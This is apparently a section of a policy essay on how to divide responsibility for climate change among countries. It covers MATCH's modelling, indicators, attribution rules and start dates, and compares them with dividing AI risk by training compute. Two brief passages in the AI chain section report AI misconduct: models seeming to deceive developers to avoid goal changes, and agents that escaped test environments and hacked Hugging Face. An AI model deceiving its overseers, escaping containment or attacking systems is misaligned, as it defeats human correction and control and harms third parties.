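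UNFCCC's *Scientific and methodological assessment of contributions to climate change* (2002) describes the process. In the first phase, each research group built or adapted a simple model and checked it against HadCM3, a large climate model run by Britain's Hadley Centre. In the second, the groups divided the warming in 2000 among four sets of countries. For the reference case, they all used figures from one database for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide emitted from 1890 to 2000.

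Thirteen groups submitted results. Their estimates for the 1990 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, ranged from 39% to 47%, and eleven of the thirteen fell between 39% and 42%. This is a narrow spread for a calculation with so many steps.

The comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks. The groups used the same emissions data, so comparing their results could not reveal errors in it. Many of the groups also followed a common specification for a very simple model. Some participants objected that leaving out whole classes of gases and feedbacks was unrealistic and could hide biases. The secretariat warned that the results were preliminary and had not been peer reviewed, and that readers should not draw definitive conclusions from them.

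Scientists can check a model's estimate of total warming against the temperature record, but they cannot measure how much of that warming came from a single country, such as France, and better models would not change this. The experts acknowledged that there was no agreed standard for judging whether a set of national shares was right. They could test the components of the calculation and see whether different models agreed, but they could not check the resulting shares. An AI formula would be even harder to check, because there is no record of total AI risk either.

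The experts also failed to agree on an attribution rule, a method for dividing a joint effect among contributors whose effects interact. Greenhouse gases do interact. Additional carbon dioxide traps about a quarter less heat than the same amount would have at the start of industrialisation, because the air already holds so much. As a result, the effects of each country's emissions, calculated separately, do not add up to their combined effect. CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, tried four rules for dividing the warming up to 1990 among four big groups of countries, and no group's share changed by more than half a percentage point. The experts cautioned that the differences could be larger for individual countries.

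### MATCH

All but one of the 16 institutions that presented work in 2002 came from developed countries, although the proposal under review came from a developing country. The scientific advisory body asked researchers to continue through an open and inclusive process that met the standards of peer-reviewed science. The United Kingdom, Brazil and Germany organised a meeting in September 2003 that set up the Ad Hoc Group on Modelling and Assessment of Contributions to Climate Change (MATCH).

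More than 40 researchers from 14 countries took part, according to the group's final report, UNFCCC's *Results of the work on scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal* (2008). Germany, the United Kingdom and Norway paid for experts from developing countries to attend. Meira Filho was a member, and Miguez sat on the coordinating committee with scientists from China, the United States and several other countries. The group aimed to recommend a single method wherever there were scientific grounds for one, and otherwise to explain the consequences of each option. It wrote four joint papers for scientific journals and presented its results to delegates at the Bali climate conference in December 2007.

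The default calculation covers carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide emitted since 1890, including emissions from land-use change and forestry. It gives these shares of the warming in 2000:

| Group | Share of warming in 2000 | Regional estimates within the group |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries of 1990 | About 40% | United States 20%, OECD Europe 14%, Japan 3%, Canada 2%, Oceania 2% |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 14% | Former Soviet Union 11%, Eastern Europe 4% |
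| Asia | 24% | East Asia with China 10%, South Asia with India 7%, South-East Asia 6% |
| Africa, Latin America and the Middle East | 22% | Latin America 14%, Africa 7%, Middle East 2% |

The regional estimates come from a separate sample calculation in the same report, so they do not add up exactly to the group totals.

On these figures, the industrialised countries and the former Soviet bloc had caused a little over half of the warming. Brazil had written its formula for Annex I countries only, so it did not apply to Brazil itself. Latin America's share was as large as OECD Europe's, mainly because MATCH counted deforestation and gases other than carbon dioxide.

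*Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2005), MATCH's first joint paper, reports the group's central finding. Climate models gave different estimates of how much warming a given set of emissions causes, but nearly the same estimates of countries' shares of it. Policy choices, such as which years and gases to count, generally affected the shares more than scientific choices, such as which model to use. For example, counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels raises the OECD share by 21 percentage points, while the thirteen models in the 2002 comparison differed by at most 8 points.

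This went further than the earlier Dutch work by den Elzen and Schaeffer, which found in 2000 that choices of method and model uncertainties mattered about equally. A later MATCH paper extended the analysis to individual countries. *Modelling and assessment of contributions to climate change* (Höhne, Penner and Prather, 2007), the group's Bali presentation, showed that five climate models gave similar shares for thirteen countries, including Brazil and the United States.

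According to MATCH's final report, uncertainty about countries' past emissions affected the shares more than the choice of climate model did. The uncertainty was greatest for land-use change, where switching from one published data set to another could cut Latin America's share from 14% to 8%. The group thought researchers could now calculate contributions from other emissions with some confidence.

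The finding limited what governments could expect from further research. A delegation that disliked its share could no longer plausibly blame the climate model, because the large differences in the calculated shares came from choices that scientists had no special authority to make, such as whether a country should answer for what it emitted in 1900.

### Why a shared error cancels

MATCH's results supported Brazil's 1997 argument that uncertainty about total warming hardly affects each country's share of it. An error that changes every country's warming in the same proportion cancels when one country's warming is divided by the total, but other errors do not.

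In a hypothetical example, country A has caused 0.20°C of warming, all from carbon dioxide. Country B has caused 0.30°C, with 0.20°C from carbon dioxide and 0.10°C from methane. The table shows how A's share would change if various estimates were 30% too low.

| What was 30% too low | Warming from A | Warming from B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20°C | 0.30°C | 40% |
| The climate's response to all gases | 0.26°C | 0.39°C | 40% |
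| The effect of methane | 0.20°C | 0.33°C | 38% |
| B's emissions of both gases | 0.20°C | 0.39°C | 34% |

Only the error in estimating the climate's overall response leaves countries' shares unchanged. An error about methane affects only the country that emits it, and an error in one country's records changes the shares most. Höhne and colleagues similarly noted that a mistake in converting carbon dioxide concentrations into trapped heat largely cancels out, while errors that depend on each country's mix of gases do not.

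Some of this would carry over to AI. Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of training compute creates. If it created the same risk everywhere, the unknown amount would cancel out, and each state's share of the compute would equal its share of the risk. But developers differ in how carefully they test and secure their models, and only some release open weights. These differences would not cancel out because, like the errors in the last two rows of the table, they affect some states more than others. Not knowing the overall level of risk would therefore be a much smaller problem for an AI formula than not knowing how developers compare.

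### What the 30% uncertainty covers

MATCH's best-known uncertainty figure, ±30%, is easy to quote too broadly. It applies only to the warming in 2003 caused by greenhouse gases that one group of industrialised countries emitted from 1990 to 2002. The group consists of Annex I countries that reported their emissions regularly, excluding the former Soviet states. The figure comes from the journal article *Tracking uncertainties in the causal chain from human activities to climate* (Prather, Penner and colleagues, 2009).

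The researchers tracked how uncertainty accumulated at each step from emissions to warming. They compared the emissions that governments reported with independent data, then estimated how much gas those emissions had added to the air, how much extra heat the gas had trapped, and how much the surface had warmed. They also used measurements of the atmosphere to rule out combinations of assumptions that did not match what had happened.

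The best estimate of the warming caused by the industrialised countries' emissions was 0.11°C, with a range of about 0.08 to 0.14°C (27% below to 32% above). The range covers one standard deviation on either side, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. Emissions from all countries over the same years caused an estimated 0.33°C, so the industrialised countries' share was one-third.

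Höhne and colleagues judged that share to be uncertain by 10% to 20%, rather than the 30%. At 20%, the group might be responsible for anything from 27% to 40% of the warming. This was an expert judgement, and MATCH's final report says that nobody had rigorously worked out how much smaller the uncertainty in a share is. Under a treaty with a proportional rule, a state at the top of the range would owe half as much again as a state at the bottom.

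The 30% figure also leaves out emissions before 1990 and all warming after 2003. The researchers chose recent emissions from countries with good records, which they described as perhaps the best-constrained case. Uncertainty grows as the calculation includes earlier emissions, which a formula based on historical responsibility has to count.

### National shares today

MATCH disbanded after its final report, and other researchers have continued the calculation with newer data. Matthew Jones of the University of East Anglia and colleagues maintain the dataset *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions of carbon dioxide*. Its November 2025 version estimates how much warming each country's emissions caused between 1851 and 2024. It covers the same three gases as MATCH's default calculation, from fossil fuels and land use.

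Jones and colleagues use a simpler method than any that MATCH reviewed. It relies on the finding, established after Brazil made its proposal, that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide ever emitted. They add up each country's emissions, converting methane and nitrous oxide into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide, and multiply the total by a warming factor. The factor is the same for every country, so it cancels out of the shares. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 counts as much as one emitted in 2000, whereas Brazil's 1997 equation gave the older tonne several times the weight.

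In the first edition of the dataset, which ran to 2021, the United States had caused about 17% of the warming from the three gases, China about 12%, Russia about 6%, and Brazil and India about 5% each. Carbon dioxide accounted for 1.11°C of the total, methane for 0.41°C and nitrous oxide for 0.08°C, according to *Identifying the culprits of global warming since pre-industrial times*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service.

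The American share is larger when only carbon dioxide is counted. Eco-Business' *World's biggest historic polluter* reproduces an analysis by the climate website Carbon Brief, which puts US emissions since 1850 at 542 billion tonnes, more than a fifth of the world total. China follows with 336 billion tonnes and Russia with 185 billion. On this measure, China has contributed 62% as much as the United States, compared with about 70% when methane and nitrous oxide are included.

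The European Union's share depends on its membership as well as its emissions. The dataset defines the EU as its present 27 members, so Britain's emissions since 1851 now fall outside the EU total. If a treaty assigned duties to the EU as a bloc, a member's departure would remove its past emissions from that total, and governments would need a rule for reassigning the duty attached to them.

Shares can also change quickly, even when the measure reaches back to the nineteenth century. In MATCH's sample calculation, the whole of East Asia had caused 10% of the warming by 2000. Two decades later, China alone had passed that figure. The two calculations use different data and start dates, but China's emissions grew so much in the meantime that its share clearly rose. A treaty that fixed national shares in 2000 would now assign China too small a duty.

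## What to measure: emissions, warming or harm

Climate models give largely similar shares for each country, so most of the remaining disagreement is about what to count. *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, Enting's presentation on the mathematics of Brazil's proposal, lists three open issues: which quantity to measure, which years of emissions to include, and how to divide effects that are not proportional to their causes.

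A formula's indicator is the quantity it measures, which can be any point on the chain from an activity to the harm it does. For climate, the chain runs from emissions through concentration and temperature to damage such as floods and failed harvests. Governments ultimately care about the damage, but simple global models cannot calculate it reliably. The indicator therefore stands in for it, as Höhne, Blum and colleagues (2010) explain in *Contributions of individual countries' emissions to climate change and their uncertainty*.

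### How the indicator changes the shares

In 1997 Brazil compared the industrialised (Annex I) countries with the developing countries at three points on this chain. The figures cover only carbon dioxide and come from the UNFCCC document that contains Brazil's proposal.

| Indicator | Annex I share | Developing countries' share | Annex I contribution for each unit from developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
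| Emissions in 1990 | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| Concentration in 1990 | 79% | 21% | 3.8 |
| Warming by 1990 | 88% | 12% | 7.3 |

Moving from emissions to warming cuts the developing countries' share by half, because the later indicators give more weight to the past.

The same shift explains why, in Brazil's projection, developing countries would match Annex I countries' annual emissions in 2037 but not their contribution to warming until 2162.

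Brazil's model left out heat loss, which exaggerated the effect of measuring warming instead of emissions. If the surface adjusts within a decade or two, the Annex I share would be closer to 79% than to 88%.

Höhne and colleagues used better models to test how much the choice of indicator matters. They compared each country's share of cumulative emissions from 1900 to 2005, of the warming in 2005 from those emissions, and of the warming that would remain in 2100 if emissions had stopped in 2005. For most of the 92 countries, the largest of the three shares was only about 10% above the smallest, but for a few it was up to twice the smallest.

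The exceptions were countries with an unusual mix of gases or an unusual history. India's share was 1.4 times larger for cumulative emissions than for warming in 2100, because India emits a lot of methane, which would be gone by then. Russia's share was larger for warming than for cumulative emissions. Russia had emitted heavily in the 1980s, and those emissions had already had their full effect, while the world's more recent emissions had not.

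All three of these indicators include past emissions. When a formula includes them, choosing between emissions and temperature makes little difference for most countries. Brazil found a larger difference because it compared a single year's emissions with a faulty calculation of warming.

### The case for temperature and its costs

Brazil accepted that annual emissions are a fair measure for some kinds of pollution. Smoke over a city or waste in a river soon disperses, so its concentration, which does the harm, rises and falls with emissions. Carbon dioxide lasts too long for annual emissions to be a fair measure. Brazil's example was the burning of Kuwait's oil wells, which produced very high emissions for a short time but had a negligible effect on the climate.

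Brazil rejected concentration as the measure because greenhouse gases do little harm in themselves. Most of the damage is roughly proportional to the rise in temperature. Brazil noted that concentration would be a better guide to the damage that occurs when temperatures rise too quickly for species to adapt easily.

Some governments had proposed dividing emissions by population, national income or land area. Brazil objected that each country would favour whichever measure made it look best. Brazil could be suspected of the same thing, since the measure it chose gave developing countries a smaller share than the other two in the table, though its formula set no targets for them.

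*Calculating historical contributions to climate change* (Höhne and Blok, 2005) compares seven indicators on whether each counts past emissions, gives less weight to old emissions as the gas decays, and includes effects still to come. Cumulative emissions are simple to add up but count old emissions in full, even though the gas decays. Another weakness of temperature, which Brazil did not discuss, is that it leaves out future effects. Because the climate responds slowly, temperature gives too little weight to the last decade's emissions, which favours regions whose emissions have grown recently.

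Only two of the seven indicators met all three conditions. One weights each gas in the air by its future effect, and the other adds up the temperature rise over time. Both require projections, so governments would also have to agree how far ahead to look.

Damage follows emissions and warming in the causal chain and is the hardest of the three to use as a measure. Ragnhild Skeie, a Norwegian climate scientist, said that extreme events and the cost of damage could be more relevant to policy than temperature but were much harder to calculate and attribute, according to IOP Publishing's *Simple climate change contribution measure remains elusive*. The cost of a flood depends on warming, but also on where people have built and how well they have protected themselves. A formula based on damage would have to separate these causes and assign a monetary value to lives lost.

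Skeie and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions*, concluded that there is no single correct answer to how much each country has contributed, and recommended publishing a range of results based on different choices. Publishing a range is good scientific practice, but a treaty needs one number for each country, so negotiators would still have to choose which result to use.

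### Dividing an effect that has several causes

Using an indicator later in the chain from emissions to warming to harm can also make the effect harder to divide among states. Damage may begin only after the total from all states passes some threshold. In that case, no state's contribution can be calculated without considering the others, and the result depends on the attribution rule.

Suppose that state A emits 8 units of a gas and state B emits 2, and that each unit above a total of 7 does $1 billion of damage. Together they emit 10 units and cause $3 billion of damage. If B had emitted nothing, the damage would have been $1 billion. If A had emitted nothing, there would have been none. Three common rules divide the damage differently:

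| Attribution rule | Damage assigned to A | Damage assigned to B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion | 20% |
| Last-added effect | $3 billion | $2 billion | 40% |
| Averaging over orders | $2 billion | $1 billion | 33% |

Proportional shares depend on emissions but not on the threshold. A state's last-added effect is the damage that would disappear if it had emitted nothing and the other state's emissions had stayed the same. The two states' effects add up to $5 billion, more than the actual damage, so the rule has to scale them down.

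Averaging over orders means adding the states one at a time, in every possible sequence, and averaging the damage each state adds. If A comes first, it causes $1 billion of damage and B then adds $2 billion. If B comes first, it causes none and A then adds $3 billion. The averages are $2 billion for A and $1 billion for B, which add up to the right total. But B's share is twice as large under the last-added rule as under proportional shares, even though everyone agrees on the facts.

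Game theorists call the averaging rule the Shapley value. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) proved that two methods climate modellers already used are versions of it. Jansma also applied the rule to an indicator with a threshold, which measures how far and for how long temperatures exceed 2°C by 2100 in a scenario with very high emissions. The model included 14 influences on the climate, such as carbon dioxide, methane and volcanoes.

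Together, the 14 influences produced 141.3 degree-years above the threshold. Run separately, they produced 108.9 in total. The remaining 23% of the combined total appeared only when the influences acted together, so dividing it among them required a rule. Averaging assigned 126.8 degree-years to carbon dioxide and 17.5 to methane, while some of the other influences reduced the total.

The exact calculation took 16,384 model runs, one for every combination. For the 35 Annex I countries in Brazil's illustration, it would take more than 34 billion. Jansma shows that a random sample of the possible orders gives a good estimate with far fewer runs.

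The rule matters much less for temperature. In *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* (2005), Trudinger and Enting tested seven rules and found that the results typically differed by no more than a few percent, about a fifth of the variation from other choices, such as the climate model and the gases included. MATCH's usual rule took the effect of a small additional amount of emissions and scaled it up so that the contributions added up to the total. In the two-state example, this rule would give the same result as proportional shares, because an extra unit from either state does the same damage.

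Governments could settle the attribution rule without much argument if they chose to measure temperature, but not if they chose damage, particularly where warming sets off abrupt changes. One reason not to rely on cumulative emissions alone, according to *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021), is that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica may melt irreversibly once temperatures pass a certain point.

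They also describe a case in which the last-added rule fails completely. Five people push a car off a cliff, although three would have been enough. The car would still have fallen if any one of them had not pushed, so under the rule nobody contributed anything. A state may be tempted to argue similarly that if it did not build a dangerous AI system, another state would. Hiller and Heitzig do not let predictions about what others will do reduce anyone's responsibility.

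Their alternative is to measure responsibility by how much a choice raises the probability of a bad outcome. This suits AI better than a measure of past damage, because the worst outcomes have not happened. But the figures need not add up to 100%. An earlier paper, *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (Heitzig and Hiller, 2020), gives the example of two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, each of whom arguably bears more than half of the responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller found no measure that was clearly better than the rest.

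### The chain from chips to catastrophe

The corresponding chain for AI runs from chips through training compute, model capability, deployment and incidents to the probability of a catastrophe. The early links are fairly easy to measure, but the effect of each link on the next becomes less certain further along.

Chips are physical objects that use a lot of power. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* cites International Energy Agency figures estimating that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projecting that they could use more than 945 by 2030. These figures include computing unrelated to AI. The number of chips in a country limits how much training its developers can do there but does not determine it, because the same chips can also run finished models.

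Training compute is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it includes the operations used to generate artificial training data, or those used in a training run that fails and has to restart. A model that continues to learn while people use it would make training harder to separate from use. Developers once used about 99% of a model's training compute to teach it to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later stages, which refine the model's behaviour, took 10% to 20% of training compute.

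More compute generally produces a more capable model, but new methods keep changing how much capability a given amount yields. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as correlated with both capability and risk, but an imperfect proxy for risk. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power on each question. A few months later o3-mini, a smaller model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, which training compute alone would not have predicted.

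Capability can be tested, at least for tasks with clear answers, but dangerous behaviour is harder to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Researchers disagree about whether such results predict what models will do outside the laboratory.

The harm a model does also depends on where people use it. A small system in a sensitive setting may do more damage than a large one kept in a research laboratory, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* points out. Developers can record how people use the models they host, but not what happens to open-weight models after people download them. Models can also do harm before they are deployed. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, had escaped from test environments.

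Incidents are closer to what governments want to prevent, but a count includes only those that people notice and report. A country with strict reporting rules could appear more dangerous than one that kept its failures secret. Frequent minor incidents also may not indicate how likely a rare disaster is.

The available numbers for catastrophe are expert opinions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. Participants could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 types of risk if governments and companies took no further precautions. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

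The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Its confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the panel's accuracy. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures represent "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The estimates are also divided by type of risk, not by country, so they could not be used directly to calculate national shares.

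### No tested function from compute to risk

The main difference from climate is that climate scientists have a tested way to calculate temperature from emissions, while AI researchers have no tested way to calculate risk from compute. When Höhne and colleagues entered historical emissions into five climate models, they obtained carbon dioxide concentrations for 2005 of 375 to 386 parts per million, compared with a measured value of 378.

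The comparison for temperature was less direct. Most of the models estimated about 1.3°C of warming from the three main greenhouse gases, well above the observed 0.7°C, because most left out other influences on the climate, many of which cool it. But scientists knew what these influences were and could measure them.

Nobody can run a similar check on a formula for AI risk. A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, and the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that no research showed that models above that threshold were particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to identify the next generation of models.

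The relationship between compute and harm may not be stable enough to discover. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, but if two training runs use the same amount of compute, one could produce a weather model and the other a system that helps users build weapons. Some compute also goes into making AI safer.

The lack of a function also limits which attribution rules an AI treaty could use. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event among the actions of individual agents. This requires estimating the risk for any subset of those actions. A simulation can do that, but nobody can reliably estimate how much lower the world's AI risk would be without one country's developers. Proportional shares need no such estimate, which is probably why a treaty would use them, whether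 or not they were accurate.

### Compute as a proxy

The best argument for measuring compute is that it is possible. Writing for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph pointed out that companies already meter, log and bill for it, and that cloud providers track its use by the hour. An inspector can verify compute because it is a physical quantity, like emissions from a smokestack, whereas judging what a model can do involves opinion. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that regulators can measure compute before a model is in use.

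Christoph also concedes that "Compute is not harm" and that a limit on compute would need support from model evaluations and incident reports. Developers might split their training runs to stay below a threshold. The risk-weighted permits Christoph suggests would account for some differences between developers, but setting the weights would require the judgements that counting compute was meant to avoid.

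Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only to decide which models need a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a two-stage system in which compute selects the models and evaluations determine whether they are dangerous. If the first stage selects a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. A formula that based national duties on compute would have no second stage to correct its errors. If one country's compute were half as risky as another's, the first country would still owe the same duty for each operation. The case for using compute as a filter is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to measure responsibility.

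Even a good proxy can stop working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, collects examples of legal rules that relied on a measurable substitute for their real purpose and later stopped serving that purpose. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. By then, buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but controls of this kind stayed in force until 2006.

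Measuring AI compute can run into the same problem. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5, because computing became cheaper and training methods improved. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more and more harmless models while missing dangerous ones that need less compute. If national shares were based on compute, a state whose developers found more efficient methods would owe less, even if their models were just as dangerous.

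The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. A treaty could state its purpose and require regular reviews easily enough. Quick updates would be harder because a new indicator would need the agreement of other states, including those whose duties it would increase, whereas the United States could change its export limits on its own.

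## When to start counting

Any formula that counts past contributions needs a start date, the first year it includes. The choice is a matter of policy, not science. Four dates recur in the climate work:

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| About 1850 | It takes in nearly all use of fossil fuels | National records from the early decades are poor |
| 1890 | The database behind MATCH's default calculation begins then, with figures for three gases | It omits four decades of early industrial emissions |
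| 1950 | The Oak Ridge table of national emissions that Brazil used begins then | It omits the first century of heavy coal use |
| 1990 | The IPCC published its first report that year, and the Kyoto targets generally use it as their base year | It omits a large part of all fossil fuel emissions |

Starting the count before 1850 would change little. Kingston calls fossil fuel use before then negligible in *Climate justice and temporally remote emissions*. Caney's *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (2010) supports this with figures showing that the world emitted 33 million tonnes of carbon in 1840 and 8,230 million in 2006.

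The reasons for starting in 1890 or 1950 are practical. Neither year marks a change in what emitters did or knew, so the only answer to a government that objected to either would be that the data start there. The case for 1990 rests instead on a moral argument about emitters' ignorance.

### What moving the date changes

MATCH compared start dates of 1890 and 1990. According to its final report to the UNFCCC, the later date lowers OECD Europe's share of the warming from 14% to 11%. It lowers the whole OECD's share by 6 percentage points and raises Asia's by 8. Applying these changes to MATCH's default shares lowers the OECD's share from about 40% to 34% and raises Asia's from 24% to 32%. If duties were proportional to shares of the warming, OECD Europe's duty would fall by about a fifth and Asia's would rise by a third.

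These shifts are smaller than the one in Brazil's 1997 illustration, where leaving out emissions from before 1990 cut the United Kingdom's share of the Annex I total from 14.13% to 4.28%. This is partly because MATCH's figure covers a whole region, which averages out Britain's unusual history. Brazil's model also inflated the effect of old emissions by leaving out heat loss. In addition, MATCH counted methane, nitrous oxide and land clearing as well as fossil fuels. Developing countries emitted substantial amounts from those sources early on, so an early start date adds to their totals too.

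The start date matters more for some climate indicators than for others. Larson, Portmann and colleagues (2019), in *Decadal attribution of historic temperature and ocean heat content change*, estimated how much each decade's emissions contributed to the state of the climate in 2017. Emissions from the previous two decades dominated the rise in surface temperature. For heat stored in the oceans, the largest contributions came from the 1970s and 1980s, although the world has emitted more in every decade since. The pattern was very similar for the part of sea-level rise caused by ocean water expanding as it warms. A 1990 start date would therefore leave out more of the cause of rising seas than of the cause of warmer air, to the disadvantage of low-lying island states.

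Larson and colleagues also had to decide how to weigh carbon dioxide emitted in 1960 against newer emissions. Each molecule trapped about 20% less heat in 2010 than in 1960, because the air held more of the gas by then. They gave old and new molecules equal weight in the present, and noted that this choice could affect policy if governments ever charged for past emissions. Counting old molecules at their original strength would make an early start date more costly for the countries that industrialised first.

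### The argument from excusable ignorance

The main moral argument for a late start date has three premises:

1. Before a certain date, emitters could not have known that greenhouse gases would do harm.
2. Nobody is to blame for harm that they could not have foreseen.
3. Nobody who is free of blame has a duty to bear the cost.

It follows that a formula should ignore emissions from before that date. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, quotes the philosopher Derek Bell, who holds that an agent who is excusably ignorant of an action's consequences should not be liable for their costs. The argument is intuitively plausible. Kingston gives the example of a walker who spits an orange pip off a mountain path and happens to set off a rockslide. Few people would hold the walker morally responsible for the damage.

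### Could emitters have known?

Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about when ignorance ended. Butt notes that the philosopher Axel Gosseries has considered 1840, 1896, 1967, 1990 and 1995. Neumayer thinks the public and decision-makers became aware only in the mid-1980s (*In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, 2000). The most common choice is 1990, when the IPCC declared it certain that human emissions were substantially increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases.

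García-Portela (2020), in *Moral Responsibility for Climate Change Loss and Damage*, objects that knowledge of climate change developed gradually. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published a study of carbon dioxide and surface temperature in 1896. In 1938 Guy Callendar presented data linking rising temperatures to rising carbon dioxide. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the US Congress that burning fossil fuels was changing the composition of the global atmosphere. On this account, an American official in 1970 was in a much better position to know about the problem than a mill owner in 1850, but a 1990 start date excuses both.

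Alexa Zellentin, whose work Butt discusses, goes further and argues that even early industrialists had some sign of environmental danger, and so should have known they were starting something they could not fully control. This seems too broad. Smoke over Manchester showed that the air was dirty, but it gave nobody a reason to expect a warmer planet, and almost any new technology has effects its inventors cannot foresee.

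Knowledge also varied within a country. Legal Planet's *Fair Compensation for Climate Damage* (2018) points to growing evidence that fossil fuel producers and other major firms understood the risks and decided to do nothing. A single national start date would treat those firms and their customers alike.

If awareness grew gradually, a formula could give emissions more weight as the evidence improved. But as Caney notes, people who had reason to think that emissions *might* be harmful should probably pay less than people who knew that they were, and there is no obvious answer to how much less. Negotiators would have to argue about a series of weights instead of a single date.

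### Can there be a duty without blame?

Most critics of the argument accept that ignorance excuses emitters from blame but deny that it excuses them from paying. Shue says in *Global environment and international inequality* that the argument rests on a confusion between punishment and responsibility. It would be unfair to charge the owners of early coal-burning factories double or triple damages, but making people pay for what they broke is not a punishment. Shue adds that someone who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating the other person as a servant.

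Neumayer removes blame from the question altogether. The atmosphere can absorb only so much gas, and Neumayer argues that everyone, whenever and wherever they live, has an equal claim on that capacity. A country that has used more than its share owes the difference, whatever its citizens knew. Neumayer calls this its historical emission debt:

debt of country i = Σ [ yᵢ(j) − (Pᵢ(j) ÷ P(j)) × y(j) ], summed over each year j from the start date to the end date

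Here yᵢ(j) is the part of the country's emissions from year j that is still in the air at the end date, and y(j) is the same quantity for the world. Pᵢ(j) and P(j) are the populations of the country and the world. A country that always had 5% of the world's people but emitted 20% of the gas still in the air would owe 15% of that gas. The equation does not depend on what emitters knew, but governments would still have to agree on the first year of the sum. Blomfield (2016) points out in *Historical Use of the Climate Sink* that the argument also needs a principle for sharing out natural resources. A government that rejects equal shares per person can reject the debt.

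Shue and Neumayer both rely on something close to strict liability, the legal rule that people must pay for certain kinds of harm even if they took reasonable care. Neumayer says that in almost every country ignorance is no defence against a claim for damages. But Kingston says that in US environmental law, strict liability usually covers dangerous or unusual activities and not matters of common usage, and few activities have been more common than burning coal. Kingston also cites the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who notes that strict liability normally requires people to have had notice that they would be held responsible, and nineteenth-century emitters had no such notice.

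Caney's simpler objection is that strict liability is unfair because it considers only the victims' interests. If treading on a certain spot injured someone on the other side of the world, and nobody could have known, charging the walker the full cost would seem harsh. Caney would charge ignorant emitters no more than they gained from their emissions, which makes benefit both a condition of the duty and a limit on it.

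### Would knowledge have changed anything?

Butt accepts for the sake of argument that early emitters were ignorant and that their ignorance excused them. Even so, Butt argues, if they would have done exactly the same had they known, their ignorance made no practical difference and they cannot use it to avoid the cost.

Butt's example is a company that makes a pesticide from either of two ingredients, depending on which is easier to buy. It learns that one of them makes people ill but keeps using both. The other ingredient later turns out to be just as harmful, although careful tests had shown no danger. The company did not know that the second ingredient was harmful, but its continued use of the first shows that it would not have cared.

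Evidence from two periods suggests that states would have behaved like this company. During much of the industrial era, the main emitters ran empires and often treated foreign populations brutally, so concern for those people's descendants would hardly have stopped them from burning coal. Emissions also kept rising after the danger was well known. According to figures Caney cites, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.1% a year in the 1990s and by more than 3% a year from 2000 to 2004.

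The later evidence is weaker than it looks because by 1990 rich countries had built their power stations, cities and transport around fossil fuels, so giving them up was much harder than never starting would have been. Butt concedes this, and also mentions that governments acted quickly on new science when they agreed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Caney objects on procedural grounds that it is unjust to treat people as if they had acted wrongly when they did not, even if they almost certainly would have.

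García-Portela argues for a more limited duty. Early emitters weighed, or should have weighed, the reasons for and against what they were doing, so it makes sense to ask them to justify it even if their reasons were good. García-Portela concludes that they owe symbolic reparation for losses that money does not cover, such as damage to a community's self-respect. That may be right, but symbolic reparation does not help negotiators who need a number.

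### Who pays for the years left out

Warming from earlier emissions remains even if counting starts late. Kingston opposes holding anyone responsible for emissions from the era of ignorance, but still sees a problem with simply counting from 1990. If the shares since 1990 divide the whole burden, countries that industrialised recently bear more of it than they caused. Asia's share, for example, rises by 8 percentage points in MATCH's test. If those shares divide only the burden from emissions since 1990, the rest falls on the victims, many of them poor. Kingston proposes dividing the older part by a separate principle, such as ability to pay.

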